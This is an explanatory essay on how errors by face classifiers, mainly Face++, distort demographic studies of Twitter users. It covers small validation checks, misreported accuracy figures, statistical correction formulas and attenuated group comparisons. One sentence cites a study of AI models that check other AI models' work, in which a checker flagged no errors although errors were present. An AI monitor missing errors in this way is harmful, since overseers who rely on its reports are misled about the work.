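Twelve gender errors is about twice as many as the example above predicts. If the true error rate had been 5.6%, a random sample of 100 would contain twelve or more errors only about 1% of the time. Face++ therefore probably did worse on Twitter pictures than on official portraits. But Chakraborty and colleagues didn't break the errors down by group, so nobody can tell whether the extra errors involved Black women, White men or everyone.

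The most cited test of Face++'s race labels, *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018), used clear headshots of 33 White, 33 Black and 34 Asian celebrities. Face++ got the race right for 93 of them and the gender right for all 100. The even split between races was a strength, because a classifier that got every Black face wrong couldn't have scored above 67%. However, the team acknowledged that the high quality of the photos might explain the result.

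The perfect gender score supports this suspicion. Women made up 47 of the 100 celebrities, so about 15 were probably Black women. If Face++ had mislabelled them at the audit's rate of 34.5%, the chance of it classifying all 15 correctly would have been about 0.2%. Either the software had improved since the audit or celebrity headshots are much easier to classify than portraits of African politicians. Either way, the celebrity test doesn't give a good estimate of the software's accuracy for ordinary users in 2016.

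Jung and colleagues also tested gender classifiers on Twitter profile pictures. Three crowdworkers judged the gender of the person in each of 1,000 random pictures, and the team kept the 592 on which all three agreed. It then used 373 of these, without explaining how it chose them. Face++ was right for 93%, Microsoft for 99%, Amazon for 98% and IBM for 78%. Removing every picture that people disagreed about makes a test easier, so 93% is probably too high for Twitter pictures in general. The team had no race labels for these pictures.

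To test whether hate-speech detectors work equally well for different groups, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, needed demographic labels for Twitter users in five languages. They had crowdworkers check the Face++ labels of 50 users per language. Averaged across languages, Face++ was right about gender for 94.4% of users and about race for 88.4%. They had merged the race categories into White and non-White, so a Black user labelled Asian would have counted as correct.

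Their results for race show how an uneven mix of people can produce a high score:

| Language | Users labelled non-White | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.8% | 96% |
| Polish | 10.5% | 96% |
| Spanish | 45.1% | 82% |
| Portuguese | 49.2% | 78% |
| English | 49.5% | 90% |

The two highest scores come from the two languages with the fewest non-White users. If the Italian shares are right, a program that labelled every Italian-language user White would be correct 98% of the time, compared with 96% for Face++. A random sample of 50 such users would contain about one non-White person, so that score is almost no evidence of how accurately Face++ classifies non-White users. The English result shows that a more even sample doesn't always produce a low score. Each user accounts for two percentage points in a sample of 50, so the differences between languages are also uncertain.

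The crowdworkers agreed with each other about race only 80% of the time, even with two categories. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be cases where people also disagreed.

### What a sample of 100 photos can reveal

Suppose that Chakraborty and colleagues had looked for a problem with Black women in their 100 pictures. At 7.13% of users, about seven of the pictures would show Black women. If Face++ mislabelled 34.5% of Black women, the chances of seeing few errors among seven would be:

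> no errors: 0.655⁷ = 5%
>
> exactly one error: 7 × 0.345 × 0.655⁶ = 19%
>
> one error or none: 24%

So about one time in four, the team would have seen at most one error and had little reason to worry. A classifier with the same 6% error rate for Black women as for lighter-skinned women would produce at most one error 94% of the time.

These figures assume exactly seven Black women, but a random sample could easily have four or ten. Allowing for that raises the 24% to about 29%.

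A more typical result, two errors among seven women, would give a measured error rate of 29%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%. Within that range, Face++ could have no particular difficulty with Black women or could do worse than guessing. Researchers have to sample many more people from a small group to get a usable error rate for it.

*Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017), a study of who reads clickbait on Twitter, included a much larger check. It compared Face++'s gender labels with the gender implied by users' names for 3,208 users, and the two matched for 84%. That is lower than in most of the small checks, though some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the gender inferred from names. If the users resembled Chakraborty and colleagues' sample, about 230 of them were Black women, enough to measure a 34.5% error rate to within about six percentage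 points. But the study compared readers only by gender and age and gave no accuracy figures by race.

Small accuracy checks are still common. *Personality Analysis for Social Media Users using Arabic language* (2024) reported 90% accuracy for gender after comparing the labels of 100 random users with their first names. *New Job, New Gender?* (2024), which used Face++ to measure bias in image generators, reported that Face++ was 100% accurate on 54 photos. Its ten student annotators saw Face++'s answer next to each photo and judged whether it was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely than asking them to label the photo themselves. Even if all 54 answers were correct, the overall error rate could still be about 5%, which in the Twitter example is nearly high enough for a third of Black women to be misclassified.

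### How later papers misreported the results

Chakraborty and colleagues reported accuracies of 88% and 79% for Face++, and kappa scores of 1.0 and 0.865 for agreement among the volunteers.

Messias and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, cited the wrong pair of figures. In a paragraph about the accuracy of Face++, they wrote that the earlier study had used human annotators to evaluate the software's effectiveness, and gave the results as 1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race. They identified these numbers as agreement between annotators but left out the 88% and 79%. Lima and colleagues repeated the passage almost word for word in 2018 to support their gender and race figures for Gab, and it also appears in *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018).

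A reader who doesn't know what kappa measures could easily conclude that Face++ made no gender errors, when it made twelve in 100. The volunteers' score isn't evidence about Face++, because it would have been the same if nobody had run the software. If anything, their complete agreement on gender makes the 88% accuracy look worse, because Face++ failed on twelve pictures that three people found easy to classify.

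Huang and colleagues overstated Jung and colleagues' results by citing them as showing that Face++ is the most accurate tool on Twitter data. Face++ was the best at detection, finding a face in all 373 pictures while the others missed between 6% and 10%, but Amazon and Microsoft were both more accurate on gender. Huang and colleagues also cited the 2017 audit as evidence that Face++ works comparatively well on darker skin. Its error rate for darker-skinned people overall was 16.5%, lower than IBM's 22.4% but higher than Microsoft's 12.9%, and it mislabelled a third of the darker-skinned women.

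*Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media* (2019) relied on the same comparison to justify using Face++ to label the people in 85,957 advertising images. It cited accuracy above 90% for gender and race, and described Face++ as at least as good as other commercial tools. The race figure came from celebrity photos. Professional advertising photos may resemble celebrity headshots more than profile pictures do, so the figure is more relevant to this study than to a Twitter study. However, the claim that Face++ was at least as good as other tools was wrong for gender.

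### Whether high accuracy is a good enough defence

Most of these researchers knew that their labels contained errors but argued that the findings were still useful. Chakraborty and colleagues made the common argument that the software will get better. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) makes it too, and also cites other teams' checks of small samples. Better software can help future studies, but it doesn't correct labels that an older version has already assigned.

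A more serious defence is that a highly accurate classifier makes too few errors to change the results. Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling*, a study of who took part in the #MeToo movement on Twitter. They inferred gender from usernames, not faces, and discussed the method's biases openly, but suspected that these biases "do not impact the overall results" because the classifier performed well. The argument would be sound if the errors were spread evenly, but an overall score can't establish that, as the Twitter example shows, and their study was specifically about groups defined by both race and gender.

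TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested whether high accuracy prevents false findings. They ran Perspective, a widely used automatic tool, on 448,000 online comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic in an analysis using Perspective's labels, but the team found no such relationship using the human ratings.

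The experiment shows that 92% accuracy isn't enough to prevent false findings, and the Face++ checks mostly found accuracy at or below about that level. But the tool classified text, so the experiment doesn't show how often face classifiers produce false findings. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. Researchers reported measures such as precision or recall in 85% of the studies, but corrected their results for the classifier's errors in only one.

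In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,000 computer-generated pictures of people at work, and it classified 76.4% of them as male. One author checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They acknowledged that the check was small, but argued that only an implausibly large error could account for the male majority.

The arithmetic supports that main result. If half of the pictures had shown women, DeepFace must have labelled 53% of those women male to classify only 23.6% of the pictures as female. The check of 50 pictures should then have found about 13 errors instead of two. A problem limited to Black women could not explain the result either, because DeepFace classified only 9.7% of the pictures as Black. Even if all of those had shown women labelled male, two thirds of the 8,000 pictures would still have shown men.

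The defence is much weaker for another of Gupta and Brown's headline findings, that 57.6% of the pictures for traditionally female jobs, such as librarian and florist, showed men. DeepFace could have produced that figure from an even split by mislabelling only 15% of the women. An error rate of 15% for women across all 8,000 pictures would produce about two errors in a check of 50, the number they found. If both errors were women labelled male, the check is no evidence against this explanation.

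Huang and colleagues accepted that their labels might not match users' real gender or race, but argued that the labels "can still be informative". If a hate-speech detector makes more mistakes on tweets by people whom Face++ labels non-White, it treats two groups of users differently, even if the labels describe those groups wrongly.

A difference between labelled groups is a real difference between the people who received those labels. But readers want to know about the racial groups themselves, and the difference between those may be smaller or larger. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that errors in inferred race can hide part of a disparity or exaggerate it.

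Finding no difference between labelled groups doesn't show that the detector is fair. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, using COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions about crime. When they inferred people's race from last names, the disparity in how a prediction model treated racial groups was 0.02, which looks negligible. When they used recorded race, it was more than 0.10. The inferred labels also reversed the fairness ranking of two types of model, so someone relying on them to choose the fairer type would have picked the wrong one.

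Zhu and colleagues recommend trusting inferred labels only when the classifier is accurate and the true disparity is small. They point out that people usually measure a disparity because they already suspect it isn't small.

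## How misclassification alters the measured size of groups

Wrong labels distort even a simple count of the people in each group. If Face++ labels some women male, counting the "female" labels will usually give too few women. The size of the error depends on the true share of women in the sample, the share of women the software labels female (its recall for women), and the share of men it labels female.

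### From the true share to the measured share

Suppose a sample has 1,000 Black users, of whom 600 are women. Suppose also that Face++ makes the same errors on them as it made on darker-skinned politicians in 2017, when it labelled 65.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men female. Then:

> women labelled female: 600 × 0.655 = 393
>
> men labelled female: 400 × 0.007 = 3
>
> measured share of women: 396 ÷ 1,000 = 39.6%

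A 60% majority now looks like a 40% minority. The general formula is:

> measured share of women = (true share of women × recall for women) + (true share of men × rate of female labels among men)

The errors cancel out only if as many men are labeled female as women are labeled male. That would happen if women were about 2% of the sample at these rates, or about 12% at the 2017 rates for lighter-skinned people. In almost any real sample, then, errors like these understate the share of women.

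Other patterns of error can make a group look larger. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, simulated networks with a 20% minority and a classifier that mislabelled a fifth of each group. The formula predicts a measured share of (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.20), or 32%, and the simulations gave about 30%. The majority was four times as large, so the classifier moved more people into the minority category than out of it. Tripling the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 people hardly reduced the error.

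Misclassification can greatly distort a group's measured size, as a test using names instead of faces shows. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) examined 19,998 North Carolina voters, a quarter of whom had described themselves as Black when they registered. A tool that used only surnames put the Black share at 5.5%. It correctly labelled 16.7% of the Black voters, who made up 4.2 percentage points of that estimate. The other 1.3 points were voters of other races whom it labelled Black.

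### Working back to the true share

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

> true share of women = (measured share − rate of female labels among men) ÷ (recall for women − rate of female labels among men)

For the invented sample, this is (0.396 − 0.007) ÷ (0.655 − 0.007), or 60%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The correction can fail. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI models that check the work of other AI models, includes a dataset in which the checker flagged no errors although there were some. No formula can recover the true number from a count of zero. A corrected share above 100% is also a warning that the error rates don't fit the sample. With the 2017 rates for darker-skinned people, even an all-female sample would be measured as only 65.5% women, so a higher measured share would prove that those rates don't apply.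 The rates could also be wrong for a sample with a lower measured share.

Correction also makes the estimate less precise. Berry and colleagues show that it divides the random sampling error by the formula's denominator, here 0.648, which makes the error about 1.5 times as large. This matters in a sample of a few hundred people but hardly at all in a sample of a million, where uncertainty about the error rates is the bigger problem.

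### Women among 1.67 million Twitter users

Messias and colleagues published how many American users Face++ assigned to each combination of race and gender, so anyone can apply the formula to the study's sample. The last column below is an illustration that assumes every race label was right. It also assumes that Face++ made the same gender errors on Black users as on darker-skinned politicians in 2017, and the same errors on White users as on lighter-skinned politicians.

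| Race label | Labelled female | Labelled male | Measured share of women | Corrected with 2017 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 107,827 | 130,954 | 45.2% | 68.6% |
| White | 595,302 | 538,625 | 52.5% | 55.5% |

In the raw counts, women are a minority of Black users and a majority of White users. After the correction, women are a majority of both groups, with a much larger majority among Black users. Face++'s labels alone therefore aren't enough to determine which group has the higher share of women.

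The corrected figure for Black users is also imprecise. The audit's 34.5% error rate has a margin of about six percentage points either way, and that uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. A larger sample of Twitter users would not narrow this range.

With the 4.1% error rate from the August 2018 retest, the correction almost disappears. Women would make up 46% or 47% of Black users, for any error rate among Black men up to 2%. The order of the two groups reverses only if Face++ mislabelled more than about 19% of Black women, assuming the other 2017 rates hold. The error rate for Black women was above that threshold in the 2017 audit and below it in the retest sixteen months later.

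### Race and gender errors together

Face++ also misclassified race, and labelling a Black woman as an Asian woman reduced the count of Black women just as labelling her a Black man did. Correcting for both kinds of error requires a misclassification matrix, which gives the probability of each assigned label for each true category.

The matrix below combines the 2017 gender error rates with invented race error rates. It assumes that Face++ labelled 10% of Black users as another race and 3% of everyone else as Black, and that race errors were unrelated to gender errors.

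| True group | Labelled Black woman | Labelled Black man | Labelled other woman | Labelled other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 58.95% | 31.05% | 6.55% | 3.45% |
| Black men | 0.63% | 89.37% | 0.07% | 9.93% |
| Other women | 2.82% | 0.18% | 91.18% | 5.82% |
| Other men | 0.02% | 2.98% | 0.78% | 96.22% |

Each column gives one equation. The measured share of Black women is the true share of Black women times 0.5895, plus the true share of Black men times 0.0063, and so on down the column. A computer can solve the four equations for the four unknown true shares. Berry and colleagues write the equations as m = Cp, where m is the list of measured shares, p is the list of true shares, and C is the matrix with true groups as columns instead of rows. The solution is p = C⁻¹m, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

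Correcting Messias and colleagues' counts for errors in both race and gender lowers the Black share of all users from 14.3% to 13.0%. Women would make up 65.5% of Black users, compared with 68.6% when the correction covered only gender. There are so many non-Black women that the 3% mislabelled as Black would make up 22% of the users labelled as Black women.

Race errors can also distort the gender balance by themselves. Suppose Face++ always got gender right and never labelled people of other races as Black, but mislabelled the race of 25% of Black women and 5% of Black men. The measured share of women, 45.2%, would then correspond to a true share of 51%.

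Face++ sorts faces into six combinations of race and gender, so its misclassification matrix has 36 entries. Only 30 have to be measured, because the last entry in each row follows from the other five. The 100-picture check of Face++ included about seven Black women, which is far too few to estimate their row.

A complete matrix also has a column for people who get no label. Pipal and colleagues include one, and it explains much of why Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, put the Black share of voters at 9.7% instead of 25%. The model gave no usable label to 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Even if all its labels had been right, Black voters would have made up at most 14% of the labelled sample. In the Twitter study, this column would hold the accounts without a usable face, so the corrections above apply only to users who got a label.

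### Who is missing from the most-followed users

For their main finding, Messias and colleagues compared each group's share of the 1% of users with the most followers (about 16,700 people) with its share of all labelled users. Black women were 6.45% of all users but 2.85% of the top 1%, which is 55.8% less than expected. Black men were 7.84% of all users and 8.75% of the top 1%, or 11.7% more than expected.

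These figures are ratios of two group sizes, and misclassification can affect both sizes. The last column below corrects both with the 2017 gender error rates. Like the earlier correction, this one is illustrative and assumes that the race labels are correct. It also assumes that Face++ made errors equally often on famous and ordinary users. Berry and colleagues make the same assumption when they use one matrix to correct both a minority's share of a network and its share of the best-connected 20%.

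| Group | Published: top 1% by followers | Corrected with 2017 rates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | +31.2% | +34% |
| White women | −7.3% | −8% |
| Black men | +11.7% | +63% |
| Black women | −55.8% | −56.4% |

The result for Black women barely changes because nearly the same error affects both counts in the ratio. If Face++ found only about two thirds of the Black women both in the whole sample and in the top 1%, dividing one count by the other cancels the error.

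For Black men, the errors don't cancel, because the male label also covers women whom Face++ mislabelled. In this illustration, women make up 43% of all users labelled as Black men. In the top 1% they make up only 17%, since few Black women have that many followers. Removing the women therefore shrinks the group much more in the whole sample than at the top:

> Black men among all users: 7.84% falls to 4.49%
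>
> Black men in the top 1%: 8.75% falls to 7.33%
>
> ratio: 7.33 ÷ 4.49 = 1.63, or 63% more than expected

The published 11.7% would then be an average of strongly over-represented men and strongly under-represented women. Black men would also overtake White men as the most over-represented group, contrary to what the paper's title, *White, Man, and Highly Followed*, suggests.

A second result is even more sensitive to misclassification. Messias and colleagues also ranked users by how often others had added them to Twitter lists, which people use to follow accounts on a topic. Black men were under-represented by 12.4% in the top 1% of that ranking, and Black women by 31.2%. Partly on this basis, Messias and colleagues conclude that Black men face a "glass ceiling" on Twitter. The same correction leaves the women's figure at about −31% but makes Black men 2% over-represented. The evidence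 that Black men are under-represented in the top 1% therefore depends on Face++ having labelled few Black women male.

Even without correcting for classification errors, Black men's measured over-representation in the top 1% depends on the comparison group. Messias's dissertation, *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter*, gives nearly the same shares of the top 1% but compares them with a subset of 304,477 users. Black men are 8.17% of that subset and 7.84% of the full sample, and this small difference reduces their over-representation from 11.7% to 7.2%. Black women's under-representation rises from 55.8% to 57.7%. The dissertation describes the subset as random, but its own test shows that the shares of Black men and Black women are each more than seven standard deviations above those expected from random selection.

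### If errors differ for prominent users

Famous people are more likely to have a professional portrait, so Face++ may well have misclassified them less often. In an earlier test on celebrity headshots, it labeled all 100 people's gender correctly. The table shows what happens if the error rate for Black women differs between the whole sample and the top 1%. The error rate for Black men stays at 0.7%, and the race labels are again assumed to be correct.

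| Black women labelled male, whole sample | Black women labelled male, top 1% | Black women in the top 1% | Black men in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | 34.5% | −56% | +63% |
| 34.5% | 4.1% | −70% | +94% |
| 34.5% | 50% | −43% | +33% |
| 4.1% | 34.5% | −36% | −4% |

If Face++ mainly mislabelled ordinary women, as in the second row, the published figure understates how rare Black women are among the most-followed users. The scenario in the last row is the least likely, because Face++ would have to do worse on prominent women than on ordinary women. But unequal errors of that kind can turn the men's over-representation into a slight under-representation.

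The finding that Black women are underrepresented in the top 1% is robust, though the size of the shortfall is less certain. To create the whole 55.8% shortfall where none existed, the software would have had to assign the wrong race or gender to more than half of the Black women in the top 1% while classifying every other Black woman correctly. Nothing in the tests of Face++ suggests errors like that.

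### Two counts of what should be the same users

Messias and colleagues write that Chakraborty and colleagues at MPI-SWS used the same dataset. But Chakraborty's team reports that 7.13% of users were Black women and 6.55% were Black men, which makes women 52% of Black users, compared with 45% in Messias's paper. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere*, which shares two authors with Messias's paper, covers 937,308 American users who shared links in the same three months of 2016, and women were 45% of those labelled Black.

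The table corrects all three counts with four possible error rates for Black women, and an error rate of 0.7% for Black men:

| Source | Measured share of women among Black users | 4.1% error | 10% error | 20% error | 34.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messias and colleagues | 45.2% | 47% | 50% | 56% | 69% |
| *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* | 44.9% | 46% | 49% | 56% | 68% |
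| Chakraborty and colleagues | 52.1% | 54% | 58% | 65% | 79% |

The 79% is very hard to believe. Black men and women are about equally numerous in the population, so a Black woman would have to be nearly four times as likely as a Black man to appear in the sample. Even 69% would require her to be more than twice as likely. Women may post more portraits than men, but the corrected share of women among White users is only about 55%, and there is no obvious reason why the habit would be so much stronger among Black women.

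One of the inputs must be wrong, probably the 34.5% error rate, which comes from official portraits of mostly African politicians rather than Americans' profile pictures.

The counts are also suspect. The two papers probably didn't analyse exactly the same users and labels, because Chakraborty and colleagues started with about 4 million usable picture links and Messias's team with 1.97 million. The average confidence that Face++ reported for its gender labels also differs by more than chance would explain (95.03% and 95.22%). The paper may have swapped its figures for Black men and Black women, but its total of 53.1% for women fits the published order slightly better.

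The error rate can't be inferred from the counts because they disagree. If women made up 55.5% of Black users, the same as the corrected figure for White users, Messias's count would imply that Face++ mislabelled 19% of Black women, and Chakraborty's would imply 7%.

Applying a benchmark's error rates to a research sample assumes that people in the same true category have the same chance of each wrong label in both samples. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026), a paper on medical statistics, calls this assumption transportability. The proportion of women can differ between the two samples, because the formula allows for that, but the classifier must mislabel women at the same rate in both.

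This can fail even when the software and the task stay the same. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used software to identify the roles of speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The software's recall, weighted by speaking time, was 57% before the pandemic, 77% in 2020 and 2021, and 64% afterwards, probably because more people joined by phone or video during the pandemic. An African parliament's website and American Twitter differ from each other more than these recordings do.

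### Middle-aged Black women and trending topics

Chakraborty and colleagues used their labels to find out who makes a topic trend on Twitter. They collected 1,430 trending hashtags, each with at least 100 labeled "promoters", people who used the hashtag before it began to trend. They called a group under-represented if its share of a hashtag's promoters was less than 80% of its share of all users, a threshold that US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. Among the combinations of race and gender, Black women were under-represented in the most hashtags. When the team added age, the most under-represented group was Black women aged 40 to 64.

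Misclassification alone can't produce such a pattern if the error rates are the same for promoters and everyone else, because two groups with the same true mix of people would then have the same measured mix, apart from chance. Constant error rates therefore can't easily explain the study's broader finding that the promoters of 88% of the hashtags differed significantly from Twitter users overall. The shortfall of Black women should also remain despite such errors because, as with the most-followed users, low recall shrinks the counts of Black women among promoters and among all users in about the same proportion.

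Chance is a bigger problem for small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues put 9.3% of users in the middle-aged group. If that also holds for Black women, then middle-aged Black women were 7.13% × 9.3%, or 0.66%, of all users. A hashtag with 100 promoters would be expected to have fewer than one of them:

> probability of no middle-aged Black women among 100 promoters: 0.9934¹⁰⁰ = 51%

A hashtag with no promoters from the group counts as under-representing it, so about half of the hashtags in question would do so even if people promoted topics at random. For White women, who were 35% of users, the figure is about 8%. The 80% rule therefore nearly guarantees that the smallest groups look the most excluded.

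The study found that Black women were under-represented more often than Black men, which chance alone doesn't explain. In a hashtag with 100 promoters, Black men would be under-represented by chance slightly more often than Black women (35% against 27%), because the data contain fewer Black men. The finding suggests that Black women really were scarcer among promoters, or that Face++ mislabelled them more often there than elsewhere.

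A constant rate of labelling error makes small counts even smaller. Suppose that 1% of users are middle-aged Black women. With perfect labels, 37% of hashtags with 100 promoters would have no promoters from this group. If Face++ labels 34.5% of these women male, 52% would appear to have none. On average, the group's measured share of promoters still matches its measured share of all users, but more hashtags fall below the 80% threshold.

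A middle-aged Black woman is counted as one only if Face++ labels her gender, race and age group correctly. In the team's own check, Face++ matched the volunteers on race for 79% of pictures and on age group for 68%. If those figures and the 2017 gender error rate of 34.5% applied to middle-aged Black women, and the three kinds of error were independent, Face++ would have labelled 0.655 × 0.79 × 0.68, or 35%, of them correctly on all three.

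If 1% of users were middle-aged Black women and Face++ correctly identified 35% of them, those women would account for 0.35 of the 0.66 percentage points in the estimate above. The other 0.31 points would be younger women, men, or people of other races, and Face++ would need to mislabel only about 0.3% of all other users to produce them. Nearly half of the people labeled as middle-aged Black women in the study would then be someone else, so the absence of people with that label from a hashtag would reveal little about actual middle-aged Black women.

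## How misclassification alters comparisons of behaviour

Most studies that use these labels compare groups as well as counting people, for example to find out whether women tweet about different things from men, or whether minority drivers earn less than others. Such a comparison can be wrong even if the labelled groups are the right size, because each contains people who belong in another. The size of the error depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are related to the behaviour under study.

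### Errors unrelated to the behaviour

Suppose that the darker-skinned women on a platform post an average of 12 times a week and the darker-skinned men 8 times. Suppose also that Face++'s errors are non-differential, meaning that among people of the same true gender, the chance of a wrong label is unrelated to how often they post. The women it labels male then post as often on average as other women, and the men it labels female post as often as other men.

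In the 2017 audit, 98.8% of the darker-skinned people whom Face++ labelled female were women, and 77.2% of those it labelled male were men. With the same precision, a researcher would see these averages:

> labelled female: 0.988 × 12 + 0.012 × 8 = 11.95
>
> labelled male: 0.772 × 8 + 0.228 × 12 = 8.91
>
> measured gap: 11.95 − 8.91 = 3.04

The true gap is 4, so about a quarter of it has disappeared. The same calculation works for any outcome. If W and M are the true averages for women and men, and f and m are the precision of the female and male labels, then:

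> measured gap = [fW + (1 − f)M] − [mM + (1 − m)W] = (f + m − 1) × (W − M)

The measured gap is the true gap times the attenuation factor, f + m − 1. This factor is 1 if the labels are perfect and 0 if they are random. It is negative, which reverses the gap, only if the labels are worse than chance.

In the audit, the factor is 0.76 (0.988 + 0.772 − 1) for darker-skinned people and 0.94 for lighter-skinned people. If the true gap between women and men were the same in both groups, the measured gap would be about 20% smaller among darker-skinned people. A researcher might wrongly conclude that gender matters less in that group.

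Most of the distortion is in the average for people labelled male. The average for people labelled female (11.95) is almost right, because nearly all of them are women. Gender errors of this kind therefore have little effect on a comparison of darker-skinned with lighter-skinned women, but they do distort the same comparison of men. If lighter-skinned women and men also posted 12 and 8 times a week, the lighter-skinned people labelled male would average 8.18 posts, compared with 8.91 for the darker-skinned ones. Gender errors alone would produce this 9% difference between two groups of men who post equally often.

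Like precision, the factor depends on the mix of people. The table keeps the 2017 error rates fixed and changes only the share of women:

| Women's share of the group | Factor, darker-skinned people | Factor, lighter-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 46% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Two studies could use the same version of Face++ and find gaps of different sizes simply because one platform has more women.

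These factors apply to portraits of politicians in 2017. With the 4.1% error rate for darker-skinned women from the August 2018 retest, and an assumed 1% for men, the factor for a mix like the audit's rises to 0.95. Twitter pictures may have been harder to classify. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Face++ matched their volunteers on gender for 88% of pictures. If the errors were evenly split between equal numbers of women and men, that implies a factor of 0.76 across all skin tones. An and Weber's recalls of 82% and 86% imply about 0.68, though that is probably too low, since a profile containing the word "husband" may belong to a woman who is mentioning hers.

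If errors are unrelated to the outcome, the gap a study finds between women and men is probably smaller than the true gap. Gaps are also harder to detect. When misclassification shrinks a gap to 0.76 of its true size, a study needs roughly 1.7 times as many people to detect it.

### More than two categories

Race labels are more complicated because there are more ways to be wrong. Xin, Hooker and Huang work through the general case in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The measured average for any label is a weighted average of the true groups inside it:

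> measured average for a label = sum over all true groups of (that group's share of the people with the label × that group's true average)

With two categories, this reduces to the attenuation formula, but with three or more, errors unrelated to the outcome can create a gap between two groups that don't differ. Suppose that Black and Asian users both post 10 times a week and White users 4 times. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are really White, the measured Black average is 8.5. If 60% of the people labelled Asian are really White, the measured Asian average is 6.4, so Black users seem to post about a third more than Asian users.

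The 60% figure is plausible. Surveys suggest that about 7% of American Twitter users were Asian, but Face++ labelled 18.3% as Asian. If the surveys are right, at most 38% of the users labelled Asian were Asian. If the rest were White, any measured difference between Asian and White users would have shrunk by more than 60%.

Xin and colleagues prove that misclassification must shrink the overall spread between groups if the errors balance, meaning that as many Black people are labelled White as White people are labelled Black, and likewise for every other pair of groups. But the errors need not balance, and in the study's own data the software labelled 140,072 Black voters White but only 82,036 White voters Black.

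### Errors related to the behaviour

Face classifiers make more mistakes on some pictures than on others, and the people in the difficult pictures may behave differently from the rest. If so, the error is differential, meaning that among people of the same true gender, those labelled incorrectly have different outcomes from those labelled correctly.

Suppose a social network has 1,000 Black women and 1,000 Black men. Half of each group have a sharp, well-lit profile picture and half have a blurry one. People with sharp pictures average 200 followers and people with blurry ones average 100, regardless of gender, so women and men both average 150. A classifier labels every man correctly, but labels 10% of the women with sharp pictures and 60% of the women with blurry pictures as male. It therefore mislabels 35% of the women, about the same error rate as Face++ had in 2017.

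> labelled female: 450 people with sharp pictures and 200 with blurry ones, average 169 followers
>
> labelled male: 550 people with sharp pictures and 800 with blurry ones, average 141 followers

Women seem to have 20% more followers than men, although there is no actual difference. The classifier misclassified the less popular women as men, which raises the women's average and lowers the men's.

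The next table adds a real difference by giving everyone of one gender 20 or 60 extra followers. The last column shows what a researcher would measure if the classifier still mislabelled 35% of women, but at random.

| True difference | Measured difference | If errors were random |
|---|---|---|
| None | Women ahead by 28 | None |
| Women ahead by 20 | Women ahead by 43 | Women ahead by 15 |
| Men ahead by 20 | Women ahead by 14 | Men ahead by 15 |
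| Men ahead by 60 | Men ahead by 16 | Men ahead by 44 |

The same classifier can therefore produce a gap where none exists, or double, reverse or mostly hide a real one. The overall error rate is 35% in every row, so a researcher can't tell from an accuracy figure which of these has happened.

The numbers above are invented, but there are some reasons to expect similar errors with real faces. Amazon's Rekognition missed more of the women whom *My Kind of Woman* classed as unattractive. If attractive people also have more followers, the software misses more of the less popular women, as in the example.

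People make the same mistake to a lesser degree. In *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), participants judged the gender and ethnicity of people in photos with and without a beauty filter. With the filter, their error rate fell by about one percentage point for women's gender and about four points for ethnicity. Those effects are small, and people may not respond to a filter as software does.

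Make-up may also link misclassification to behaviour, since classifiers may use it as a cue for gender and #makeup was among the most distinctively female hashtags in An and Weber's study. If women who wear make-up in their pictures are both easier to classify and more likely to tweet about it, the people labelled female will use the hashtag more than women in general do. Men mislabelled as female would lower the figure. The hashtag is surely more common among women, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

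### Tests with names and addresses

Repeating an analysis with self-reported race or gender is the best way to find out how labelling errors change a finding. Researchers have done this several times for software that infers race or gender from names and addresses. These tools don't use faces, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of Face++, but they provide real cases in which both the inferred and the self-reported category are available.

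*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared survey answers from 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. Part of the reason is that Chinese names lose information about gender when they are spelled in the Latin alphabet, so a masculine and a feminine name can both become "Wei".

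Lockhart and colleagues measured the labelling errors but didn't re-estimate any findings about the scholars. Their figures imply that the tool mislabelled roughly 2% of men and 7% of women. With those error rates, the attenuation formula gives a factor of about 0.93 for the whole sample. For Chinese scholars, the factor is 0.48 if half of them are women. A study of publication rates, for example, could measure the gender gap almost correctly overall but miss about half of it among Chinese scholars.

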